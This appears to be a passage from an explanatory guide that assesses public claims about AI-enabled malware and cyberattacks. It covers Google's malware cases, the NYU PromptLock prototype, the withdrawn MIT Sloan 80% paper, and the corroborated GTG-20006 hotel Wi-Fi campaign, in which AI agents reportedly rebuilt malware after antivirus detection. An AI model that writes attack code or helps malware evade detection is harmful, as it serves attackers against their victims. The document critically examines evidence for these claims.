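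Google uses the label "AI-enabled malware" more broadly, applying it to CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which it found in Russian-linked intrusions against Ukrainian organisations. Google concluded that a model had written filler code to make these programs look more ordinary. LONGSTREAM, for example, has 32 checks for daylight saving time. Nothing in Google's account suggests that either program contacts a model when it runs.

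| Malware | What the model does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Is meant to rewrite the program's code | Samples of an unfinished program |
| HONESTCUE | Supplies code while the program runs | Google's May 2026 report describes the program but no attack |
| PROMPTSPY | Chooses taps and swipes on a phone | Google describes the program but no victims |
| APT28's program | Supplies commands for collecting files | Google saw APT28 use it against Ukraine |
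| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote filler code beforehand | Google found them in intrusions against Ukrainian organisations |

Only APT28's program both calls a model and was used in an attack that Google confirmed, though a headline could describe all of these programs as "AI malware used by hackers". In the CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM cases, Google confirmed the intrusions, but the model was used only before the malware reached a victim.

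### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used a freely available model to write malicious scripts and automatically selected whether to copy or encrypt a victim's files.

ESET soon learned that the program came from New York University's engineering school. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it as a research prototype, called "Ransomware 3.0", to show that language models could carry out complete attacks. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking where it came from, and ESET found it there.

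iTnews writes that ESET took the files for functional ransomware made by malicious actors, and adds that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. ESET's announcement was more careful than this suggests. It called PromptLock a proof of concept, though it also called the threat "very real". The mistake was about who had made the program, and the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware" made it easy for readers to assume that criminals had.

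A sample on VirusTotal proves only that somebody uploaded a file. The uploader may be a victim, a criminal checking whether antivirus programs recognise the file, or a student. The same limit applies to the ScopeCreep malware samples on VirusTotal, although OpenAI also had the developer's conversations.

Even after the correction, the prototype is evidence that a model can run the stages of a ransomware attack in a laboratory, but it isn't evidence that any criminal had done so by August 2025.

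### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Another correction concerned the statistic in the subtitle of a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a security vendor.

The sentence behind the subtitle made a narrower claim, attributing 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI", as quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. That is roughly 2,260 of the more than 2,800 incidents in the analysis. The figure includes every attack by a group that supposedly used AI, whether or not the group used it in that attack. If a group carried out 400 attacks and one member once asked a chatbot to correct a ransom note,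 all 400 would count.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. A sentence about groups that use AI became a subtitle about AI-driven attacks, and then an MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". The method would also give higher figures as chatbots spread. If every ransomware group now uses AI for something, the figure would be 100% even if no group had automated an attack.

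Security researchers disputed the paper's evidence as well as its wording. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticized Anthropic's espionage report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it claimed without proof that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that it included Emotet, which had not existed for years. In a post that circulated on Hacker News, a technology forum, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins complained that the paper never explained its criteria for deciding that a group used AI. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, noted that the paper cited advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, none of which mentioned AI.

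MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025, more than six months after the date on its title page. Techzine reported that the blog post stayed up under a more neutral title about AI's broader role in cyberattacks. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, MIT Sloan was forced to withdraw the paper.

The withdrawal removed the support for the 80% figure, but nobody in the dispute showed what the true share was. The critics' strongest point was that readers could not trace the number to evidence about particular attacks, which would have been a problem even if the number had been right.

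### Hotel Wi-Fi attacks seen from two sides

The case of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that broke into companies managing hotel Wi-Fi, was better corroborated. On 23 July 2026 the security company ReliaQuest documented attacks on the sign-in pages of Wi-Fi networks in hotels and conference centres. Travellers who tried to connect landed on fake Microsoft login pages. According to CyberInsider, ReliaQuest did not attribute the attacks to a known actor.

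Eight days later, Microsoft (2026) published its own investigation of the campaign, which it named CaptiveCrunch. It attributed the attacks to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard and reported that they also delivered malware. When Anthropic described GTG-20006 in September, it referred to Microsoft's CaptiveCrunch report as an account of the method Anthropic had seen.

| Point of comparison | Microsoft, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
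|---|---|---|
| Way into the networks | Still under investigation, but similarities suggested access to shared services | At least three companies that manage hotel Wi-Fi |
| What guests met | Fake login pages and malware posing as updates | Pages that delivered malware |
| Name of a Windows program | "Cloud Sync Service" | "CloudSyncSvc" |
| Effect on a victim's computer | Blocked updates to Microsoft's antivirus program | Froze security updates |
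| Phones | Signs of attacks on Android | Malware for Android and iPhones |
| Actor | A subgroup of Midnight Blizzard | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard |

The two reports match in specific details, including program names that are almost the same. Microsoft suspected that the attackers had reached services shared by several venues. Anthropic had records of the attackers' work and identified companies that provide such services. Microsoft also found widespread compromise of these networks in several countries. Together the reports leave little doubt that the campaign was real and reached its targets.

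The reports give much less independent support for the automation. Microsoft wrote that it had observed the group using AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations, but it did not say how large a portion or which tasks. It also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so some of what it knew about the group's AI use may have come from them. Anthropic's attribution relies partly on public reporting, which may include Microsoft's. Because the two reports may draw on each other, they are weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be, even if both are accurate.

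Microsoft found some evidence of AI use in the malware itself. One program had a consistent style and full notes explaining its developer's decisions, which Microsoft took as a sign that the author "might have" used AI to write it. Google used the same kind of evidence in its zero-day case, but Microsoft stated its conclusion more cautiously. Microsoft also saw the group change another program rapidly. Agents rebuilding the malware after antivirus products detected it, as Anthropic described, would explain the speed, but so would a busy team of programmers, so the claim that agents did the rebuilding still depends on Anthropic's records.

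### Questions to ask about a new claim

These questions apply to any future report of an automated campaign, whether it comes from an AI company, a security vendor, a university or a journalist summarizing one of them.

- What did the investigators actually have? Chat records, a program file, an agent's output and a victim's records each support different conclusions. If a report doesn't say which it relies on, its confidence is hard to judge.
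- Which verb describes the tool? "Explored", "designed to" and "planned to use" all stop short of "used". Headlines and summaries often choose a stronger verb than the detailed account does.
- What did the model do, and when? It may have written the code beforehand, supplied commands during the attack or chosen the next step by itself. Only the last two put the model to work in the attack, and a ban affects them differently from code that is already finished.
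- What did people still do? A useful answer covers preparation and checking as well as the attack, because an operator may have spent weeks building a system that then ran for an hour.
- What does the number count? A percentage may refer to tasks, hours, accounts, attacks or groups. For a number of organisations, the reader should look for the word "targeted" and then for a separate count of successful break-ins.
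- Who first said that it worked? If the answer is the operator, a salesperson or the tool's own dashboard, the claim needs support from someone with no reason to exaggerate.
- Did a second investigator start from different evidence? Ten news stories about one company's report are still one source. A victim's records or a captured server would add something new, even if they confirmed only part of the account.
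- Has anyone corrected the claim since? The first announcement of PromptLock and copies of the MIT paper are still easy to find, and neither the date nor the name of a respected institution will warn a reader who stops there.
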